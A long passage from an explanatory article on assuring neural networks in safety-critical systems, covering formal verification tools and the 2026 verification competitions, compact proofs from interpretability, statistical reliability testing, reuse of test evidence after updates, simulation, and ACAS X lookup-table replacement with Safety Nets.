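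With s = 1 they force y to equal z, and with s = 0 they force y to be 0. The solver then searches for the largest possible output. This method is also complete but slow for large networks, so developers combine it with faster ones. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, a tool that uses exact solving for the first few layers, linear approximations for the next and zonotopes alone for the rest. If the result is inconclusive, RefineZono can give the exact solver the whole problem, along with the bounds it has already found.

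| Method | Bound for ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) | Bound for ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.5) | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 | No |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Branch and bound with linear bounds | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Mixed-integer linear programming | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed on 3,373 properties in the main track. The organisers ran the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. They gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one.

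α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It combines branch and bound with linear bounds whose slopes it optimises, much like the choice of 0.5 above. It settled 3,164 properties, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers produced it in two months by having Claude Code write it.

The table shows the winner's results on nine of the 24 sets of properties.

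| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 (300 neurons) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
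| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | not listed | 3,072 or more | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks, which replaced a lookup table, advise a pilot when to turn. When researchers first verified them, some properties took days to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a time limit of under two minutes for each, and α,β-CROWN proved many of them in about two seconds.

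No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers. These networks save memory and energy by restricting most of their weights to +1 and −1. An engineer who chose one for a car because it runs on a small chip would also have chosen a network that is much harder to verify.

The shares in the table don't show how often a verifier would succeed on a typical property. For several image classifiers, the proposers removed the properties that a simple method could prove, to make the competition harder. The winning team also proposed or helped propose seven of the sets.

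### Accuracy and certified accuracy

Most properties for image classifiers concern robustness. The verifier takes an image that the network classifies correctly and tries to prove that the answer stays the same if every colour value changes by up to some limit. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows each to rise or fall by up to 8. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof.

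Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make these proofs possible. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and lorries.

| Images and limit | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
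| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At a limit of 8/255, the standard network classified 5,719 of 10,000 images correctly. The verifier certified 3,549 of these and ran out of time on 134. For the remaining 2,000 or so, some permitted change makes the network misclassify the image. More computing time could therefore add little more than one percentage point to the certified accuracy. It could help much more for the wide network at 2/255, where 14% of the images were still undecided.

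Accuracy fell from 83.54% to 57.19% when the developers trained the same design for the larger limit. A car maker would probably not accept a camera model that is wrong on two images in five, even if it came with proofs covering a third of the images.

Each proof covers a huge number of images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 8 in either direction, giving 17 possible values, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ combinations, all of which would look nearly the same to a person. Rain on the lens or a pedestrian's step to the left changes many colour values by far more than 8, so the proof doesn't cover the next frame of a film or a different pedestrian. For new photographs, certified accuracy is still a statistical estimate, like ordinary accuracy, and depends on how well the test images represent the road.

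### Why size is a poor guide

Each of the 18 properties in the VGG-16 result concerned small changes to a single image, and in some of them only one pixel changed. When the inputs can barely vary, most ReLUs in the network stay either active or inactive, so the verifier has few separate cases to check. The result therefore does not show that verifiers can handle networks with 138 million parameters in general.

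Another set of properties, MetaRoom, concerns networks with up to 7.4 million parameters that recognise objects in a room while the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 properties. The permitted movements were about a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a camera on a car moves when a door closes.

The number of inputs matters as well. Five tools settled every property of the lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can divide a square into small pieces far more easily than it can divide a space with thousands of dimensions.

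By contrast, the drone controller's network has only 275 parameters, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools to prove anything about it. Its properties cover whole regions of the drone's possible states. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard it is to prove a property of them. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can change sign, which makes the same property harder to prove without changing the function the network computes.

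*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) noted that most work in the field concerned small changes to images. The 2026 competition also included two attempts to cover a wider range of images, and both replaced the camera with a stand-in. In one, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. This property is nearly the contract for the braking car's camera model. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 properties, but for 12 of them they found counterexamples.

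The other attempt used a generator for the aircraft-taxiing task described earlier, in which a network steers by camera along the centre line. Nine tools settled all 60 properties, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. These proofs cover many aircraft positions and images, which is much more than robustness around one photograph, but only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway, the proofs don't apply to one. Tests are again needed to check whether the generator's images resemble those from the real camera.

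### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program, and a bug in it can lead it to "prove" a false statement. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong or missing answers for 8 of the 13 tools, ranging from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, a newcomer. These counts combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, which are less dangerous because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

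False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported counterexample if running the network confirms it. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full points. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have been right every time, but the proposers had removed most properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that this set may not expose unsound tools.

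Another tool, SobolBox, tries many inputs and reports a property as proved if no output comes close to violating it. Its developer describes these results as unsound, yet it reported 204 properties as proved, and the organisers penalised only two of its answers. Such answers can be correct without being proofs, but a safety case that relies on a property holding for every possible input needs a proof.

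Researchers therefore also test verifiers with properties whose answers they already know. One set, SAT ReLU, translates 100 logical puzzles into networks. Half the puzzles have a solution, which serves as a counterexample to the property. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier, gave 14 wrong answers on this set. Another set, SoundnessBench, was proposed by the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN and contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in this set but also made its only recorded mistake there. Another verifier, CORA, found none of the counterexamples but reported no false proofs.

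Rounding is a subtler source of error. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get different outputs from the same network. If the limit is 1.5 and the exact maximum is 1.4999999, a proof that the output stays within the limit is correct for exact arithmetic, but the program in the car might still produce 1.5000001.

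Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that violated the conditions by a small margin. But that changed the problem and allowed two contradictory answers to both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the organisers don't count it against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. For other tools, engineers can leave a margin, for example by proving a limit of 1.49 when they need 1.5.

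In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check, as theorem provers already do. A checker can be much simpler than a verifier, so fewer people would have to trust α,β-CROWN or a program written by an AI system.

### Networks in a control loop

All these properties concern a single run of a network, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes the next input. To prove that a car never gets too close to the one in front, a verifier has to account for every possible drive, using a method called reachability analysis. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states. It then bounds the network's outputs for that set, works out the set of states the car could be in when the network next runs, and repeats the process from that set. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, no drive can reach one within the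 time covered.

Each set has to contain every state the car could reach, but it usually contains some impossible ones too, and these errors accumulate. Suppose a car is within 1 metre of its lane's centre, and at each step the network corrects half of the offset. After one step, the car is really within 0.5 metres of the centre. But a calculation with intervals ignores the connection between offset and correction. It combines any offset between −1 and 1 with any correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so the car could appear to be 1.5 metres away. After ten steps the calculated offset is up to about 58 metres, while the real one is less than a millimetre. To avoid this, the tools use formulas that preserve the connection between the state and the network's output.

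Sasaki and colleagues report on a 2026 competition in which four such tools attempted 12 problems. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car that follows another at about 30 metres per second. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, and the front car suddenly slows down. For the next 5 seconds, the distance between them must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, or about 52 metres at the starting speed. The network runs every tenth of a second, so the tools must follow 50 steps. All four proved the property, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

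The fastest of them, immrax, solved a slightly different problem, because it models the network as reacting continuously. This didn't change the answer for the car, but it did for a pendulum. The other three tools proved that the pendulum's controller works, while immrax found that it fails. So a proof based on the wrong timing doesn't carry over to the real controller, even if the network and the machine are the same.

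The result can also depend on assumptions about how people behave. In one problem, networks tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft about 130 feet below, but leave the pilot some choice of how hard to accelerate. The pilot's aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted range, the two aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically during the ten seconds covered, but they do come that close if the pilot always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings them closest.

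Other problems remain difficult:

- A quadrotor has to climb to a given height and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only for a range of starting positions and speeds a hundred times narrower.
- A cart has to balance a pole, with a network that runs every 0.02 seconds. Only CORA proved this, after reducing each starting range to 40% of its original width.
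- A spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from another spacecraft. No tool proved this for all the required starting states.

All the networks have at most about a thousand neurons and receive exact positions and speeds, not images. The list of solved problems was almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several. Training made a bigger difference for a robot that drives around an obstacle, where CORA needed 412 seconds for an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

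Before the camera model exists, a team could use such an analysis to prove the conditional claim by widening the controller's inputs to cover any error the camera's contract allows.

### Transformers and compact proofs

Language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of words or word fragments, called tokens, and use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier token affects the next output. Small changes to pixels have no obvious equivalent in text, and the interesting properties concern whole classes of sentences. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first worked out how a network does its task, then used that knowledge to shorten a proof of its accuracy.

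Each of their networks had one layer, read four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and was trained to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can run the network on all of them. This proves the network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 networks, but the length of the proof grows extremely quickly with the number of tokens.

Gross and colleagues found that the networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, almost regardless of its position, and then copy whatever they attend to. A shorter proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It covers the remaining sequences by assuming the worst possible order. Even shorter proofs rely more on the explanation and less on direct checking.

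| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The result covers every possible input, not just those near one example. The work also showed that a more faithful explanation of a network gives a tighter bound.

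The losses in the shortest proof come from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. These parts look like random noise and mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. If a thousand parts each add an unrelated error of +1 or −1, the total is typically around 30, but the worst case is 1,000. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". When they treated such errors more crudely, one of their short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, although the network was almost always right.

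*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) judges compact proofs favourably as a way to grade explanations of a network, because a good explanation should make the proof shorter and tighter. The results have been closer to negative for certifying large language models. Even for a one-layer network with a task as simple as finding the largest number, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would mean checking 10¹⁵ combinations of three tokens. In large models, errors can grow through the many layers, and few tasks have such a clear right answer.

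Gross and colleagues also had to write each proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the signals in all layers of a model as combinations of simpler features. The recipe bounds the error of this description one layer at a time:

error in layer l ≤ K × (error in layer l − 1) + new error in layer l,

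where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 3 in every layer, ten layers could magnify an early error 59,049 times. The recipe produced useful bounds for single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, but the bound for the complete model was too loose to guarantee anything. Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. In the original crosscoders, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total at each neuron, on average. Training raised this to 80%, and the description of the model became about 20% less accurate.

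Other researchers have turned to smaller claims about a model's inner workings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), that paper's method can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full network over a continuous region of inputs, but both it and compact proofs still work only on small models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for every input within a small distance of a given one. Such a certificate can support an explanation of what the model does near that input, but it doesn't establish that the model's answer is correct.

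## Test evidence and what carries over between stages

A proof about a camera model covers small changes to particular photographs, or images that a generator can produce. The team has to test the model to find out whether it recognises real pedestrians on real roads. Testing takes so long that the team will want to reuse old results after every change. Whether it may do so depends on what it can conclude from a run of successful tests.

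### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the braking car meets 1,000 obstacles and stops for all of them. If it failed once in 100 obstacles on average, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the team can practically rule that out. If it failed once in 1,000, the chance would be 37%, and the team can't rule that out at all. The usual 95% bound is the failure probability p at which the chance of passing all n tests is exactly 5%:

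(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 tests, p is 0.2991%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound for n tests is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

If k of the n tests fail, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, and the earlier formula is the case k = 0. One failure gives about 4.7/n and two give about 6.3/n. A team that wanted to show a failure probability below 0.3%, and saw one failure, would therefore need about 1,580 tests in total instead of 1,000.

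Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a car worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that this car is within the bound, which also depends on how likely the car was to be good before anyone tested it.

### One failure in a billion hours

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues take the 275 million figure from a RAND Corporation study.

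Aviation rules are much stricter. They require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the usual numerical equivalent, a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. To show this with tests alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take some 340,000 years with one aircraft, or 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

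Butler and Finelli's classic 1993 paper on the problem, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure, which is 1.14 million years on one computer or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

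They also examined two shortcuts. In one, engineers repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs, but finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to run tests faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a month, because at ten tests a second engineers could finish in 16 days. A flight-control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing would save little time. The same is true of the imaginary car's camera, which takes ten images a second.

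Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion and asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. Good development practice and design analysis raise the level of reliability that engineers can justify, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the increase was far too small for requirements like these.

Testing can readily support more modest claims. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a failure probability of one in 1,000 per mile might suit some farm or factory vehicles, and demonstrating that takes about 3,000 miles.

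### The conditions behind the calculation

The formulas above are valid only if three things are true:

- The test inputs come from real use, in the same proportions. A summer of driving says little about ice.
- The trials are independent, so that one success doesn't make the next more likely.
- The system stays the same during the tests and afterwards.

Tests often lack independence without anyone noticing. An hour of driving gives the camera model 36,000 images, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so the hour may contain only a few dozen separate tests. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the effect on confidence in a monitor that decides whether a car may carry out its planned manoeuvre. If an assessor has some doubt about independence, their confidence in the monitor grows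 at first as successes accumulate, but after a very long run of successes it falls again and eventually approaches zero. It falls because an unreliable monitor could also produce such a run if conditions stayed easy for long enough.

Replacing a stand-in or retraining a network breaks different conditions for different parts of the car:

| Change | Tests of the camera model | Tests of the braking logic | Tests of the whole car |
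|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model replaces a stub | None exist yet | Same program, new inputs | Different system |
| The team retrains the model | Different system | Same program, perhaps new inputs | Different system |
| The car moves to another city | Same model, new inputs | Same program, perhaps new inputs | Same system, new inputs |

A million simulated miles with a stub that reports exact distances are therefore tests of a different system from the finished car. They remain valid tests of the braking logic, but only for exact distances. If the team had instead tested the braking logic with errors across the whole range its contract allows, those tests would still be useful after the real component replaced the stub, though they wouldn't show how often each error occurs.

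Retraining can also spoil the test set. Suppose the team trains 20 camera models, each with exactly the failure rate it wants to rule out, and tests them all. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team can correct for this by requiring 99.75% confidence for each model, which doubles the number of tests. Looking at the failures and training on similar images is worse, because the test images then no longer represent new ones. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, allows teams to evaluate several models on one test set but warns that they must control this carefully.

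### Adding what the team knew before the tests

The rule of three ignores everything the team knows apart from the test results. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge in a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate before the tests, and updates the prior with the results. But nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some target, but not for saying how the probability is distributed above and below it. When tests show no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on that distribution.

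Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks only for the part the engineer can defend. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, the engineering goal. Many priors agree with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim the team wants to make. For the claim that the failure rate is at most p, after n miles without a failure, the worst prior has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets its goal of ε, or it is just worse than p. The resulting confidence is

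θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the example, p is the fatality rate of human drivers and ε is a hundredth of it. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets this goal, 95% confidence in the claim takes 69 million miles without a fatality, a quarter of the RAND figure. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles. The two approaches need about the same number of miles when the prior confidence is 50%.

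Ninety per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a lot to have before the car has driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on a simple safety monitor without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. The method can't support any claim stricter than ε, however far the car drives, because the prior gives no grounds for one.

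### Counting miles driven before an update

Now suppose the old version has driven those 69 million miles and the team installs a new one. It believes with confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more fatality-free miles the new version needs to support the same claim:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
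|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that a new car assessed from scratch would need, because that assessment starts with a direct 90% belief that the car meets the engineering goal. Here, the only belief about the new version is the comparison with the old one, which leaves a 20% chance that the new one is worse. Driving more miles in the old car cannot reduce that doubt. If the team has independent grounds for believing that the new version meets the goal, it should state them and use them as well.

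*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the final probabilities for the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly better. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old system fails once in 10,000 uses and a 50% chance that it always fails. The new system differs only in the bad case, where it fails once in 100 uses. After the new system passes 100 tests, someone using the old probabilities would rule out the bad case and expect one failure in 10,000 uses. But even in the bad case, the new system has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, because the improvement has made the bad case harder to detect. The correct expectation is about one failure in 360 uses.

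A change of surroundings can be easier to handle than a change of network. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the habit of either counting all old evidence or discarding it all. In their example, an unchanged car moves from winter driving, where 14% of scenarios are difficult, to summer driving, where 9% are. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident in each season separately that the car meets its goal of at most one failure in 10,000 scenarios. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. This ratio doesn't apply generally, and additional winter driving adds progressively less. The paper leaves changes to the car itself, such as retraining, to future work.

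The level of detail in the old records also matters. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who know only that the monitor failed with assessors who also know whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. In one example, after a single failure, the less informed assessor needs roughly ten billion further successes to regain 95% confidence, while the better informed one needs about ten trillion, because the failure may be of a kind that a good monitor would almost never produce. Combining the two kinds of failure can therefore give a dangerously optimistic result, even though it looks cautious. For the braking car, the log should record missed pedestrians and ghost braking separately.

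### Extending operation step by step

A team may be able to show that a fleet will be safe for the next few months even if it can't show this for the fleet's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about airliners. It estimates that an airliner type makes about 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful one may make tens of millions of flights. The test flights can't support a prediction of safety for all of those, but together with evidence from development they may support one for the few aircraft in service in the first six months. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when there are more aircraft.

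Bishop and colleagues worked out how far each step may go. Their prior is the probability that the system has no design fault that could cause an accident, and they again assume the worst about everything else. With a prior of 92%, a trial period without accidents gives 95% confidence that there will be no accidents in a further period about five times as long.

The worst case can be checked by hand. It is a faulty car with about a 70% chance of getting through the trial. Before the trial, the probability of a faulty car was 8%. Afterwards it is

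0.08 × 0.7 / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7) ≈ 5.7%.

Over a period five times as long, a faulty car has only a 0.7⁵, or 17%, chance of avoiding an accident, so the total risk is 5.7% × 83%, or just under 5%. A worse fault would probably have caused an accident during the trial, and a milder one would be less likely to cause one afterwards.

The prior needed for 95% confidence rises with the length of the step:

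| Next period, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability of no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

If the team wants confidence in the system over a period a hundred times as long as the trial, it needs about the same confidence before the trial as it wants afterwards, so the trial adds almost nothing to it.

These periods are measured in vehicle-months of driving, so a growing fleet gets through them faster. Five vehicles that run for two years accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which supports another 600. That is ten years for the same five vehicles, but only about ten months if the factory adds ten vehicles every month. If the factory adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the shortest period ahead is about 15 months.

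Bishop and colleagues think the method suits machines that do a narrow task in a controlled place, such as a heavy truck in a mine. A 92% chance of no dangerous fault is implausible for a consumer car that relies on machine learning. For the car's first tests, they accept a very small failure rate instead of a perfect record, because this approximation works over short periods. One test car could drive for a month, three for the next month and nine for the month after. A prior of about 80% would then give 90% confidence at each step.

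One accident ends the argument because it proves that the system had a fault. An update also ends it unless the team can show that the change made nothing worse. There is also an ethical objection, because other road users face the risk while the evidence accumulates. At the start, the only basis for thinking they are safe is the team's prior, and if it is too optimistic, they could be hit before the team discovers the error.

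### Simulation as evidence

Simulated miles are much easier to collect than real ones. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. If simulated miles counted like real ones, a requirement of 275 million miles without a fatality would be easy to meet.

A team can measure how well a simulator agrees with reality by repeating real runs in it, with the same speeds and positions, and comparing the results run by run. Matching overall failure rates is not enough. If the car fails in 2% of runs both on the track and in the simulator, but never in the same runs, the simulator has predicted none of the real failures. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of planners by matching collisions scene by scene.

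The dangerous disagreements are runs that pass in the simulator and fail on the road, because

P(failure on the road) ≤ P(failure in the simulator) + P(pass in the simulator, failure on the road).

Suppose the car passes ten million simulated runs, and the team repeats 300 real runs in the simulator and finds no dangerous disagreement. By the rule of three, the probability of failure in the simulator is at most 0.00003%, but the probability of a dangerous disagreement may be as high as 1%. The bound on the probability of failure on the road is therefore about 1%. If the car also passed all 300 real runs, those runs alone would give the same bound.

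To rely on simulated runs it hasn't compared with real ones, the team needs a reason to expect the two to agree. For the brakes, that reason may come from physics. If simulated and measured stopping distances never differ by more than half a metre, and engineers understand why, they can require a half-metre margin in every simulated run. Such a reason is much harder to find for images, because nobody knows in advance which details of a picture a network relies on.

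Even data from real driving may need simulation to interpret. When the car brakes and no collision follows, the log doesn't show whether braking prevented a collision or was ghost braking. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, including how other drivers might have reacted. They caution that the answer depends on the model used, and their own statistics don't account for wrong answers. Simulator errors can therefore affect the results of tests on public roads.

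Both Zhao and colleagues and Bishop and colleagues use simulation mainly to support the prior. This is reasonable, but the simulator's accuracy matters just as much. In the example of human-level safety, raising the prior from 10% to 90% reduces the required driving by about 400 million miles, and that increase could come from a simulator that makes rain look too thin. Simulation is more trustworthy for finding faults, because the team can check each simulated failure on a track.

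### Keep, discount or discard

For each set of old test results, a team can go through the following steps before it starts new tests:

1. Write down what the tests ran: the version of every component, including stand-ins, the conditions, and how someone decided whether a run had failed. Without these records, discard the results as statistical evidence.
2. Keep the results if neither the tested part nor its inputs have changed. Tests of how the brakes respond to a command remain valid after the team retrains the camera model, as long as the new model doesn't lead to commands outside the tested range.
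3. If only the inputs have changed, keep results that cover everything the contract allows, but measure again how often each input occurs. Discount other results by comparing the old and new conditions, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do, or repeat the tests.
4. If the tested part has changed, discard the old count unless there is independent evidence that the new version is no worse. With such evidence, state the confidence as a number and use it to discount the count. Counting old miles in full requires certainty.
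5. List the reasons why the remaining results might mislead, such as developers having trained on the test images. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for autonomous systems, call these reasons defeaters. Answer each one or discard the results it affects.
6. Keep every past failure as a test case, even after discarding the rest. The new version should pass it, but the pass doesn't count towards the 3/n bound, because the developers knew the question in advance.

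## Replacing the stand-in and updating the model

When the trained camera model is ready, the team replaces the stand-in with it and decides what to recheck. That depends mostly on how fully the stand-in defined the right behaviour. A lookup table gives the correct output for every input it lists, so engineers can compare the new component with it directly. A contract only sets limits, and an earlier model is sometimes wrong. A stub with fixed or perfect outputs defines too little for a useful comparison, so a team that used one has to write a contract before replacing it.

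### Replacing a complete reference

With a complete reference, the team runs both components on every input the reference covers and compares the outputs. It has to decide beforehand what counts as agreement, such as the same advice or a number within some tolerance, and what to do about each disagreement.

Engineers have gone furthest with this in aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X is a family of systems that advise a pilot, or an unmanned aircraft, how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed a score in advance for every piece of advice in every listed situation, and the system gives the advice with the best score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw scores fill hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, a table for horizontal manoeuvres needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while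 a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) reports that neural networks that imitate the table take up less than 3 megabytes.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used networks with the tables they replace. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. Any difference counted as a mismatch, so some mismatches may be a weak turn instead of a strong one. Because most situations need no turn, an overall accuracy score would hide the low agreement on turns.

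A Safety Net corrects every such mistake. Engineers train a network on the full table, run it on every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a small table with the right advice. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. Engineers don't set aside test data, because the full table contains every input the network will receive. For the same reason, overfitting (memorising the training data) is helpful here, though it is normally a fault.

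Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of the system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
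| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

These figures imply about 7,500 corrections for turns and about 800,000 for climbs and descents. Both systems would fit on current aircraft computers and respond far faster than the required once per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the larger one to about 20 MiB. The real ACAS X covers many more speeds and distances, so its Safety Net would be much larger.

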